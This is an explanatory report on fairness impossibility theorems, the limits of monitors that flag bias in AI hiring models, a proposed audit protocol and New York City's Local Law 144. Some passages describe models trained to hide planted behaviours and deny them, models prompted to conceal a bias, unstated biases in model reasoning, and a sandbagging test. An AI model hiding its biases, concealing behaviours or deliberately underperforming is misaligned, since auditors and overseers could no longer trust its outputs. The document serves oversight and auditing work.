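The theorems grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news outlet ProPublica published an analysis of data from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups.

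Chouldechova showed how both claims could be true. In the county's data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. Given those base rates, a tool with equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants, which raised the ratio further.

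These base rates count arrests, as Raghavan (2024) explains in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, and arrests depend on policing as well as on crime. Hiring data has the same weakness if managers underrate the work of one group. The theorems take the recorded outcomes as given, so a model that meets a criterion on those records may not meet it on people's real performance.

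### What a verdict of "unbiased" leaves out

Suppose the employer with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 could adjust its screener to meet any one criterion. The table shows three possible versions, with 1,000 applicants from each group.

| | Equal precision | Equal error rates | Equal interview rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview rate | A 50%, B 20% | A 50%, B 32% | A 35%, B 35% |
| True positive rate | A 80%, B 80% | A 80%, B 80% | A 64%, B 90% |
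| False positive rate | A 20%, B 5% | A 20%, B 20% | A 6%, B 21% |
| Precision | A 80%, B 80% | A 80%, B 50% | A 91%, B 51% |

If someone certifies one of these versions as "unbiased" without naming a criterion, the claim is true under one criterion and false under another. More data about the applicants wouldn't settle which criterion is right, because the table already gives every rate.

A monitor for name effects could favour one fairness criterion over the others. If a screener ignores names and is equally precise for each group, the monitor raises no flags. An employer that wants equal error rates or equal interview rates might then apply a different threshold to each group. If the software infers the group from the name, some decisions will depend on the name, and an accurate monitor will flag them. Raghavan describes a legal version of this conflict, where pressure not to use demographic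 attributes in decisions makes it harder to equalise error rates.

Naming a fairness criterion makes a monitor's verdict checkable, but passing a list of criteria doesn't certify fairness in general. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) treat a criterion as a requirement that some function of people's data has the same average in both groups. For demographic parity, that function is the model's decision. They proved that if the groups' data differ in any way, a model that satisfies every criterion on a finite list will violate some criterion not on the list.

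This standard is very demanding, since the violated criterion may be one that nobody considers relevant to fairness. It also matters less in practice than one might expect from the theorem. In the COMPAS data, two well-chosen criteria captured nearly all of the difference between the groups, and the remainder was too small to measure.

Another of their results concerns the inside of a model. An engineer might try to remove all information about the group from the activations, so that any decision based on them would be fair. Smola and Smola proved that this fails when base rates differ. If a set of features has the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same true outcome, it can't help to predict the outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, each group must satisfy

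|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p_A − p_B|

where ε is the gap in interview rates and ρ is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. In the version with equal error rates, TPR exceeds FPR by 60 points and the base rates differ by 30 points, so ε + ρ must be at least 18 points. The interview gap is exactly that.

Karvonen and Marks's edits to activations don't contradict this result, because the gaps they closed were between copies of the same résumés under different names. Both groups had equally strong applications and therefore equal base rates.

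### The monitor's own errors

A monitor that flags biased responses is itself a classifier, and the property it predicts is bias. Suppose 10 percent of the responses about group A and 2 percent of those about group B are biased, in a task where reviewers can label individual responses. The monitor has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05 in both groups, so it meets equalized odds. With 10,000 responses about each group, its flags would be:

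| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Biased responses | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 800 | 160 |
| False flags | 450 | 490 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 64% | 25% |

Reviewers would confirm almost two-thirds of the flags about group A but only a quarter of those about group B. If they came to expect false alarms about group B, they might dismiss real cases of bias against it.

An engineer could try to equalise precision instead. By Chouldechova's identity, 64 percent of flags about group B would be correct if the group's false positive rate fell from 5 to 0.9 percent and its true positive rate stayed at 80 percent. Raising the alarm threshold for group B would reduce false flags, but the monitor would probably also miss more biased responses, so the true positive rates would no longer match.

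Reporting a calibrated probability of bias doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose biased responses get an average score of 0.6 in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues' equation then gives unbiased responses an average score of 0.044 if they are about group A and 0.008 if they are about group B. Unbiased responses about group A therefore score more than five times as high, on average, as unbiased responses about group B.

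The two exceptions are little help to a monitor. Perfect detection is unrealistic, and for sampled decisions, individual responses may have no correct label. Equal base rates would mean that bias is equally common in responses about both groups, and whether that is true is often what the auditor is trying to find out.

### Limits that come from missing information

The theorems restrict which combinations of rates are possible. They don't imply that bias is undetectable, because an auditor with the right data can still measure each rate. They also don't imply that activations are uninformative, because Kleinberg and colleagues' proof assumes a system that already knows the exact share of people with the property for every combination of features. Their result covers human decision-makers as well as software, so no improvement in probes short of perfect prediction would remove the conflict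 between fairness criteria.

A monitor that reads one response at a time is limited because it lacks information about other applicants and true outcomes. This limit is separate from the conflict between fairness criteria, and it remains even when base rates are equal. Supplying the missing information would solve the monitor's problem, but the criteria would still conflict at an employer with unequal base rates.

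Tests with matched pairs avoid the conflict because a model can ignore names regardless of base rates. Smola and Smola likewise exclude individual and causal definitions of fairness from their framework.

The theorems also don't justify every gap. In the hiring example, the 15-point difference in false positive rates is mathematically unavoidable only at that level of accuracy, though a supplier might defend it as unavoidable in general. If precision and the true positive rate both rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the false positive rates would be 10 and 2.5 percent, and the difference would halve to 7.5 points.

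Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived a general formula for scores that are calibrated over the whole population, though not necessarily within each group:

miscalibration + imbalance = MSE × ( P(A | Y = 1) − P(A | Y = 0) )

Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences in outcomes between people in the two groups who have the same score. Imbalance is a weighted sum of the differences in scores between people in the two groups who have the same outcome. MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. In the example, group A makes up 71 percent of the capable applicants and 38 percent of the others, so the bracket is 0.71 − 0.38 = 0.33. Halving the MSE would halve the total on the left.

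In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments, many methods for improving fairness mostly replaced one violation with another, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total violation. But violations in opposite directions can cancel out in this formula. For instance, the total is zero when base rates are equal, even if the model has large violations of both kinds.

### Accepting small differences

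Exact equality may not be necessary. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed small differences between groups in false positive rate, false negative rate and precision, then counted the combinations of whole-percentage rates that were mathematically possible. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten percentage points. They concluded that a five-point tolerance is often sufficient when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by up to 20.

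Suppose two groups have base rates of 50 and 40 percent, the true positive rate is 80 percent in both, and precision is 82 percent in the first and 78 percent in the second. The false positive rates are then 17.6 and 15.0 percent, so the groups differ by less than five points on all three measures. If the base rates were 50 and 20 percent, with the same precisions and true positive rate, the false positive rates would differ by 12 points.

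This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved an approximate version of their theorem. A system can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. Bell and colleagues add an estimate of how much difference a practical tolerance allows.

They also searched five real datasets for selections of people that would keep all three differences small, and found at least one for all but 3 of 32 combinations of outcome and protected attribute. One failure involved a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27 percent for rural students and 9 percent for urban ones. The base rates in a task about travel time were slightly further apart but closer to 50 percent, and the search succeeded for a wide range of selection sizes.

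However, this search used people's true outcomes, which a real model doesn't have when it makes its decisions. It shows that a suitable selection exists, but not that a model could find it, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that could. They also note that base rates differ at least as much between combinations of attributes, such as race and sex, as between groups defined by one attribute. A fixed tolerance therefore helps less as an auditor divides the population more finely.

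A tolerance in percentage points can also allow a large relative difference when the property is rare, as bias usually is. Suppose an engineer reduced the monitor's false positive rate for group B to 1.1 percent without changing its true positive rate. Its precision for that group would rise to 60 percent, compared with 64 percent for group A. All the differences would be below five points, but an unbiased response about group A would still be more than four times as likely to be flagged as one about group B.

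### Equalising one kind of error

Another option is to keep calibration and equalise only one kind of error. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) proved that this is sometimes possible, but that two different error conditions cannot both hold alongside calibration unless prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Their method takes a random share of the group that has fewer errors and replaces each person's score with the group's base rate, which makes predictions for that group less informative.

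Suppose the screener gives calibrated scores, with these averages:

| | Group A, before | Group A, after | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Would not do the job well | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The method equalises the average scores of capable applicants by giving half of group A a score of 0.5, whatever their applications contain. The scores stay calibrated, and capable applicants average 0.6 in both groups. But nobody in group B is better off, and the difference in average score between the groups' less capable applicants has grown from 0.2 to 0.3.

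Pleiss and colleagues proved that if the original scores cannot be improved, no other method can keep calibration and equalise the chosen error measure with fewer errors than theirs. In an experiment on predicting income, equalising false negatives between men and women widened the gap in false positives. In a heart disease experiment, the adjustment added few errors because the groups were already almost equal on the chosen measure. For COMPAS, they could not equalise false positives and keep calibration, because even replacing every score in the better-predicted group with that group's base rate would not have closed the gap.

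A monitor using this method would ignore the activations behind a random share of responses. It would usually be better to improve detection for the group on which the monitor makes more errors, for instance by labelling more responses about its members. Pleiss and colleagues similarly recommend collecting more data or better features for Black defendants in COMPAS.

Raghavan discusses a more useful relaxation, in which a classifier can pass some cases to a person. If the classifier decides only a subset of cases in which the groups have equal base rates, it could meet all the criteria on that subset. A hiring monitor that sends difficult cases to a reviewer could work similarly. But the theorems still apply to the whole process, including the reviewer's decisions, so an audit that covers only the automated part could make the process look fairer than it is.

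### Choosing a criterion by purpose

Some researchers argue that the conflict largely disappears once the purpose of a decision is clear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three examples. If a positive result only leads to a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most. If it leads to detention, equal false positive rates matter more, because each false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. If a doctor applies one threshold to everyone's risk score, the score has to be calibrated. Chouldechova similarly considers demographic parity well suited to employment and admissions but difficult to justify for predicting reoffending.

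This reasoning works fairly well for a monitor, since its flags usually have a specific use. If a flag sends a rejection to a human reviewer, the main concern is missing biased rejections in either group, which favours equal true positive rates. The reviewer can correct false flags, though this takes time. If a flag automatically blocks the response, nobody corrects the errors, so false positive rates matter more. If reviewers use the score to decide which cases to read first, it should be calibrated in both groups.

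Choosing a purpose is harder for the hiring model itself because several parties have a stake in the same decision. An employer may care most about precision, a capable applicant about the true positive rate, and a regulator about the ratio of interview rates. Raghavan's survey finds no consensus on which measure should take priority. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) adds that every standard group criterion may be morally inappropriate in a particular context.

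Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. On this view, an auditor should examine how an organisation uses the software. Equal interview rates, for example, do little for a group if managers reject most of its members after the interview.

The conflict may also become less severe over time. Erman, Furendal and Möller, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, describe imperfect prediction and unequal base rates as background conditions of the impossibility results, and these can change. *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) argues that collective efforts to remove the inequalities behind unequal base rates could eventually make fairness possible. If group B has fewer qualified applicants because of worse access to training, better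 access would bring the base rates closer together, but changing the screener or its monitor could not.

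## How to audit a monitor that is said to detect bias

Suppose a supplier offers an employer a monitor that "detects bias" in hiring decisions. An auditor can test this claim by building models with a known bias and checking whether the monitor's flags match it. The auditor can't use ordinary hiring records, because nobody knows which of those decisions the monitor should have flagged.

The protocol below has six steps. Some of them use published methods for auditing models, but combining them to audit a monitor is a new proposal, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

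Most of the published parts of this audit come from four groups. Cyberey and colleagues set out a framework for stating, before testing a model, what it must do. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools for finding behaviours that researchers had planted in models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searched for biases that models leave out of their written reasoning. Guan and colleagues released code that chooses test cases using one set of samples and scores them on another.

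| Step | Task | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State the claim precisely | Adapted from Cyberey and colleagues |
| 2 | Build test models with a known bias | Published method; the set of four models is a proposal |
| 3 | Measure errors by group on new data | Standard practice |
| 4 | Compare the flags with separately measured name effects | Published ways to measure effects; the comparison is a proposal |
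| 5 | Run placebos | Adapted from published steering tests |
| 6 | Repeat on new tasks and model versions | Published for models; a proposal for monitors |

### State the claim

The claim should name a definition of bias, the groups, the applicants, the task and the model version. It should also include a number that decides whether the monitor passes. A supplier might make either of these claims:

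- If the monitor flags a one-word decision, another name would change that applicant's chance of an interview by at least 10 percentage points.
- The monitor's scores for a month's applicants, taken together, estimate the gap in interview rates between groups to within 2 points.

The first claim is about the effect of a name and the second is about demographic parity, so a monitor could pass a test of one and fail a test of the other.

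In Cyberey and colleagues' framework, the auditor first describes how an organisation will use the model, then sets a requirement. For a protected attribute this is usually invariance, meaning the model's sensitivity S to the attribute must satisfy |S| ≤ ε, where ε is the largest sensitivity the auditor considers negligible. The auditor should fix both ε and the method before seeing any results. With ε at 10 points, for example, the legal model Saul-7B fails under one of the two race directions Cyberey and colleagues tried and passes under the other.

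### Build test models with a known bias

Screeners One, Two and Three can serve as test models, with Screener Zero as a control. It ignores names and selects on a test score that has the same distribution in both groups. The table shows what the auditor should expect for each claim.

| Test model | Planted bias | Flags from a sound monitor of name effects | Sound estimate of the interview gap |
|---|---|---|---|
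| Screener Zero | None | False alarms only | 0 points |
| Screener One | Uses the name | On decisions that the name affects | 10 points |
| Screener Two | Uses employment records, which differ between groups | False alarms only | 10 points |
| Screener Three | Uses the name in opposite directions for two types of job | On decisions that the name affects, for both types of job | 0 points |

The four models cover every combination of name effect and gap, so a supplier who gives one verdict for both claims will be wrong about two of the models.

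To test a monitor that reads activations, the auditor needs real language models that behave like these screeners. The quickest way to plant a bias is to put an instruction in the prompt. Arcuschin and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B on loan applications. In 40 cases, the instructions told the model to hide the bias, and their method detected 34 of these and identified the direction correctly each time. In the other 40, the instructions told the model to state the bias openly, and the method correctly excluded all of them because it looks only for unstated biases. All 80 cases had a planted bias, so the test doesn't measure how often the method raises false alarms on unbiased models.

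An internal monitor might pass this kind of test by detecting the instruction rather than its effect, because the model's activations reflect both. Training the bias into the model avoids this problem, but Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training can leave traces that are easy to read in the activations. A probe might react to those traces whatever the training was about, so Screener Zero should go through the same amount of extra training, on harmless examples.

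Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses described the behaviour.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with only a chat interface and in 58.0 percent with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied text fragments for the target model to continue.

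Tools that read or edit activations were less useful. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

The behaviour most like a group bias was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and everyone else normal feedback. None of the activation tools helped the agent find it. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models, because the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.

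These success rates measure whether an agent can work out what a model has learned to do, not whether a monitor flags the right responses. In some runs, a tool reported features closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent still didn't make the connection. An employer's reviewers could make the same mistake with a monitor's flags, so an auditor should also test what the reviewers conclude from them.

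### Measure errors on data the monitor has not seen

The auditor runs the monitor on new applications and reports its true and false positive rates for each group, at the alarm threshold the employer will use. Each matched pair must go entirely into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the probe could do well on the test by recognising résumés from training that reappear under another name. The test should also include names and job postings that did not appear in training.

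Planted effects should vary in size. A monitor that detects a 20-point effect may miss a 2-point effect, which is closer to the size researchers have found in some real models. Small effects and rare errors take many more test cases to measure.

### Measure name effects without using the monitor

The auditor needs to know how much names affect the model's decisions before judging whether the monitor's flags are right. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such effects, testing seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions without choosing in advance which attributes to test.

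First, a language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests attributes that might affect decisions. Another language model then rewrites each test application in two versions, one with more of the attribute and one with less, and the model under test decides on both. The test of each attribute uses up to 2,500 applications.

McNemar's test checks whether the decisions favour one version. It uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. If the model accepts only the first version in b pairs and only the second in c pairs, the usual statistic is

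χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 percent level. In the hiring study by Gao, Jiang and Yan, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White-coded name in 953 pairs and only the Black-coded name in 443, which gives a value of 186. Gemma-3 12B's mortgage decisions split 12 to 10, which gives 0.18.

Testing many attributes produces false findings by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent level by the number of attributes, so with 50 attributes each result needs a p-value below 0.001. Arcuschin and colleagues also check the results in stages, which would normally give chance more opportunities to produce a false finding. To prevent this they use the O'Brien-Fleming rule, which sets a very strict limit at first and relaxes it as data accumulate:

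α(t) = 2 × ( 1 − Φ( z / √t ) )

Here t is the share of the applications used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the cutoff for the final test. If the final p-value limit is 0.001, z is 3.29. Halfway through, the search stops early with a finding only if the p-value is below about 0.000003. A second rule drops an attribute if its simulated chance of reaching significance falls below 1 percent. Together the two rules saved about a third of the cost.

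Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions than for applicants from majority religions (p ≈ 0.000001 over 2,500 applications). The model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications, it called the same debt-to-income ratio a serious obstacle in one version and a minor concern in the other.

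The 95 percent confidence interval for this effect runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, which is wide for such a small p-value. The interval formula treats the two versions as separate samples, whereas McNemar's test uses the pairing. This probably also explains why 17 of the 52 reported biases have intervals that include zero.

Arcuschin and colleagues want only unstated biases, so they discard an attribute if the model cites it in more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision flips. In one hiring test, better English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but the search excluded this effect because the model usually mentioned it. An auditor of monitors should change this part of the method and keep both stated and unstated effects, because a monitor for name effects should detect both.

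Every unstated gender bias in the study favoured women, and every unstated race or ethnicity bias favoured minority groups, so a monitor trained only on examples of bias against women and minorities might miss all of them.

The search gives an average effect for each attribute, but the auditor also needs an effect for each application. If the decision is one word, the auditor can measure that effect exactly by running the model on the application under both names. The auditor can then check whether the name effect increases with the monitor's score. This comparison uses changes in probability, so it avoids the wide bounds on causal recall that apply to individual rejections.

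### Choose and score test cases on different samples

If the model writes out its reasoning first, the auditor has to estimate each effect from samples, and chance can make a name look influential when it isn't. In their April 2026 release, Guan and colleagues take 30 samples of each version of a prompt. They previously kept every test case with a positive estimated effect, but about half the cases with no true effect would also have a positive estimate.

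A stricter rule keeps a case only if its estimated effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error. Using the same samples to choose cases and to score the monitor creates a "winner's curse", because the cases that pass tend to be those where chance exaggerated the effect. In the earlier example, where changing the name raises the rejection rate from 60 to 70 percent, a case with 30 samples of each version usually needs an observed difference of at least about 24 points to pass, more than twice the true effect.

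Guan and colleagues therefore split the samples of each version at random, using 18 to decide whether a case qualifies and the other 12 to score the monitor, so a lucky result in the first set doesn't carry over to the second. They still drop a case if the effect in the second set isn't positive, which brings back a little of the exaggeration. If fewer than 10 percent of cases qualify, they don't report a score.

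The new rule changed one of their own results, from a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately gives wrong answers. The monitor's score had appeared to fall late in a training run, when the model was hardly sandbagging and the scores mostly reflected noise. Under the new rule, no score is reported after about step 600 because too few cases qualify.

Hiring audits could easily run into the same limit. Suppose that for one application in ten, the model rejects the applicant 60 percent of the time under one name and 70 percent under the other, and that for the rest it rejects the applicant 60 percent of the time under either name. About 11 percent of the affected applications and 3 percent of the others would pass the first stage. Only about 4 percent of all applications would pass, and the name would have no effect on nearly three-quarters of those. The auditor would need many more samples,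 test models with stronger effects, or one-word decisions.

### Run placebos

A placebo is a change that should not affect a sound monitor. The simplest placebo replaces each name with another from the same group. If the applicant's chance of an interview stays the same but the flag changes, the monitor is reacting to particular names. Tripathy and Buckmann similarly used pairs of names from one racial group to test steering.

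The auditor can also train an identical probe on shuffled labels. This probe should do no better than chance on new data. If it does better, information has probably leaked from the training data into the test data.

An auditor can also compare the monitor with a simple rule, such as flagging every rejection of someone with a B name. That rule needs no activations, so the monitor is worth having only if it does clearly better than the rule.

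Placebos can also show what a model is responding to. Arcuschin and colleagues found that one model preferred applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. To see whether the preference was for languages in general, they tested four other models with Spanish, French, German and Mandarin, using 200 pairs for each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to 2.0 points. This suggests that the models respond partly to ethnicity or culture, but none of the effects remained significant after the full correction for multiple tests.

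### Repeat on new tasks and model versions

A result on one task may not apply to another. Arcuschin and colleagues no longer found the preference for Spanish when they tested for it on loan applications with a different model. Their results were more stable when they repeated the search on the same task. In five runs with Gemma 3 12B on loans, they found a gender bias every time and a preference for better English four times, and no two runs contradicted each other.

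Sheshadri and colleagues found that how useful a tool was also depended on how the test models had learned their behaviour, so an auditor should plant each bias in more than one way. The auditor should also repeat the audit when the supplier updates the model, because a probe with the same weights may measure something different in the new activations.

Repeated tests can agree and still be wrong. In the courtroom task, Cyberey and colleagues ran steering tests with two different race directions. Both tests found bias of the same sign in conviction rates for all four models, with sensitivities of 6.6 and 6.4 points for Ministral 8B. But both results disagreed with those of the test that stated the defendant's race in the text. The steering tests could share a flaw that the text test doesn't have, or the text test could be the flawed one.

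### One audit from claim to verdict

Suppose the supplier makes the first claim above, that a flag means a different name would change the applicant's chance of an interview by at least 10 percentage points. The claim covers one-word decisions on office and warehouse jobs. The auditor sets three pass marks before testing. The monitor must flag at least 70 percent of affected decisions for each type of job. It must flag at most 5 percent of other decisions in each group. Swapping names within a group must change few flags.

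The auditor trains four language models to behave like the screeners and gives each one 1,000 new applications from each group. Running every application under both names shows exactly which decisions the name affects. In Screeners One and Three, the name changes the chance of an interview by 20 points for half of the applicants and has no effect on the others. The invented results are:

| Test model | Affected decisions flagged | Other decisions flagged, group A | Other decisions flagged, group B |
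|---|---|---|---|
| Screener Zero | None exist | 40 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |
| Screener One | 800 of 1,000 | 20 of 500 | 20 of 500 |
| Screener Two | None exist | 40 of 1,000 | 140 of 1,000 |
| Screener Three, office jobs | 400 of 500 | 10 of 250 | 10 of 250 |
| Screener Three, warehouse jobs | 100 of 500 | 10 of 250 | 10 of 250 |

The monitor does well on Screener One. The average name effect is 19 points among the 840 flagged decisions and 3.4 points among the rest. Flagging every rejection of someone with a B name would catch only 35 percent of the affected decisions, and half of the flags would be wrong. Swapping names within a group changes 2 percent of the monitor's flags, so it also passes the placebo test.

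The monitor catches only 20 percent of affected decisions on warehouse jobs. All of its training examples favoured group A, but Screener Three favours group B for these jobs.

The monitor also fails on Screener Two, where it flags 14 percent of decisions about group B although the name affects none of them. The extra flags fall on group B applicants with employment gaps. The two groups' flag rates differ by 10 points, and so do their interview rates. This match is a coincidence, but the supplier might cite it as evidence that the monitor has found the disparity. The auditor can test that claim with the second employer's applicants, where half of each group has gaps. There the monitor flags about 12 percent of group B and 4 percent of group A, although both groups get interviews at the same rate.

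The auditor therefore rejects the claim as written. A narrower, accurate claim would be that the monitor flagged 80 percent of the tested models' decisions on office job applications in which the name changed the chance of an interview by 20 points. The claim should also include the false alarms about group B. The auditor can't promise that most flags will be right in real use, because precision falls when name effects are rare.

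### Impact ratios under New York City's Local Law 144

New York City already requires some employers to commission bias audits, but these audits measure something different. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that substantially help to decide whom to hire or promote. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

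impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category

The 80 percent rule of thumb uses the same comparison. Group B's ratio is 0.75 for Screeners One and Two, and both groups have a ratio of 1.00 for Screener Three. The calculation uses decisions and group labels, so an employer can't replace it with a monitor's flags. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls these studies "disparate impact audits" because they cover only one type of bias and only race and gender.

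The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In one of DCWP's examples, the lowest ratio is 0.98 by sex and 0.84 by race, but 0.79 for Native American women. The 0.79 comes from 7 selections among 17 applicants, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but must still report its size and selection rate.

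If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the calculation uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide differences among the highest scorers. Two groups might each have half their members above the median, but if the employer interviews only the top tenth, one group could still get most of the interviews.

The audit must use data from real use of the tool unless there is too little for a statistically significant result. The auditor can't have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in it, and the same rule would be sensible for audits of monitors. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes DCWP guidance that the employer must publish the results but need not act on them.

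Compliance has been hard to check. Metaxa and colleagues (2025) found 116 public audits from the law's first 16 months and had great difficulty locating and reading them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. DCWP had told the City Council that it received few complaints, but three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

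Enforcement may become stricter. DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) described the agency as more aggressive under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more staff and money and a new data analysis division. It advised companies to list the automated employment tools they use. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

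### Statements an auditor may sign

The table, also a proposal, lists statements an auditor of a monitor might face. "Alone" means without group statistics or further runs of the deployed model.

| Statement | Evidence it needs | Can a per-response monitor support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The monitor identifies an applicant's group correctly 90 percent of the time." | New applications with known groups; error rates for each group | Yes, after testing |
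| "In these test models, the monitor flagged 80 percent of decisions with a 20-point name effect." | Planted biases, exact name effects, false alarm rates and placebos | Yes, after testing |
| "In the employer's model, flagged decisions have larger name effects than unflagged ones." | Random samples of both kinds, run again under other names | Yes, with the extra runs |
| "Stereotyped assessments are 5 points more common for group B." | Flags on all assessments, group labels, and trusted labels from each group | It can help with the estimate |
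| "Changing the name lowers the interview rate by 2 points." | Matched pairs from the stated set of applications | Not alone; the pairs are enough without it |
| "The name caused this rejection." | Fixed decisions under both names, or a replay with the stored random numbers | Not alone |
| "The employer meets demographic parity." | Decisions and groups for the whole applicant pool, and a tolerance | Not alone |
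| "The employer meets equalized odds." | The same, plus true outcomes for hired and rejected applicants | Not alone |
| "The employer complies with Local Law 144." | An independent audit of impact ratios, published results and notices to candidates | No |
| "The monitor raised no flags, so the model is fair." | A named criterion and the evidence for that criterion | No |
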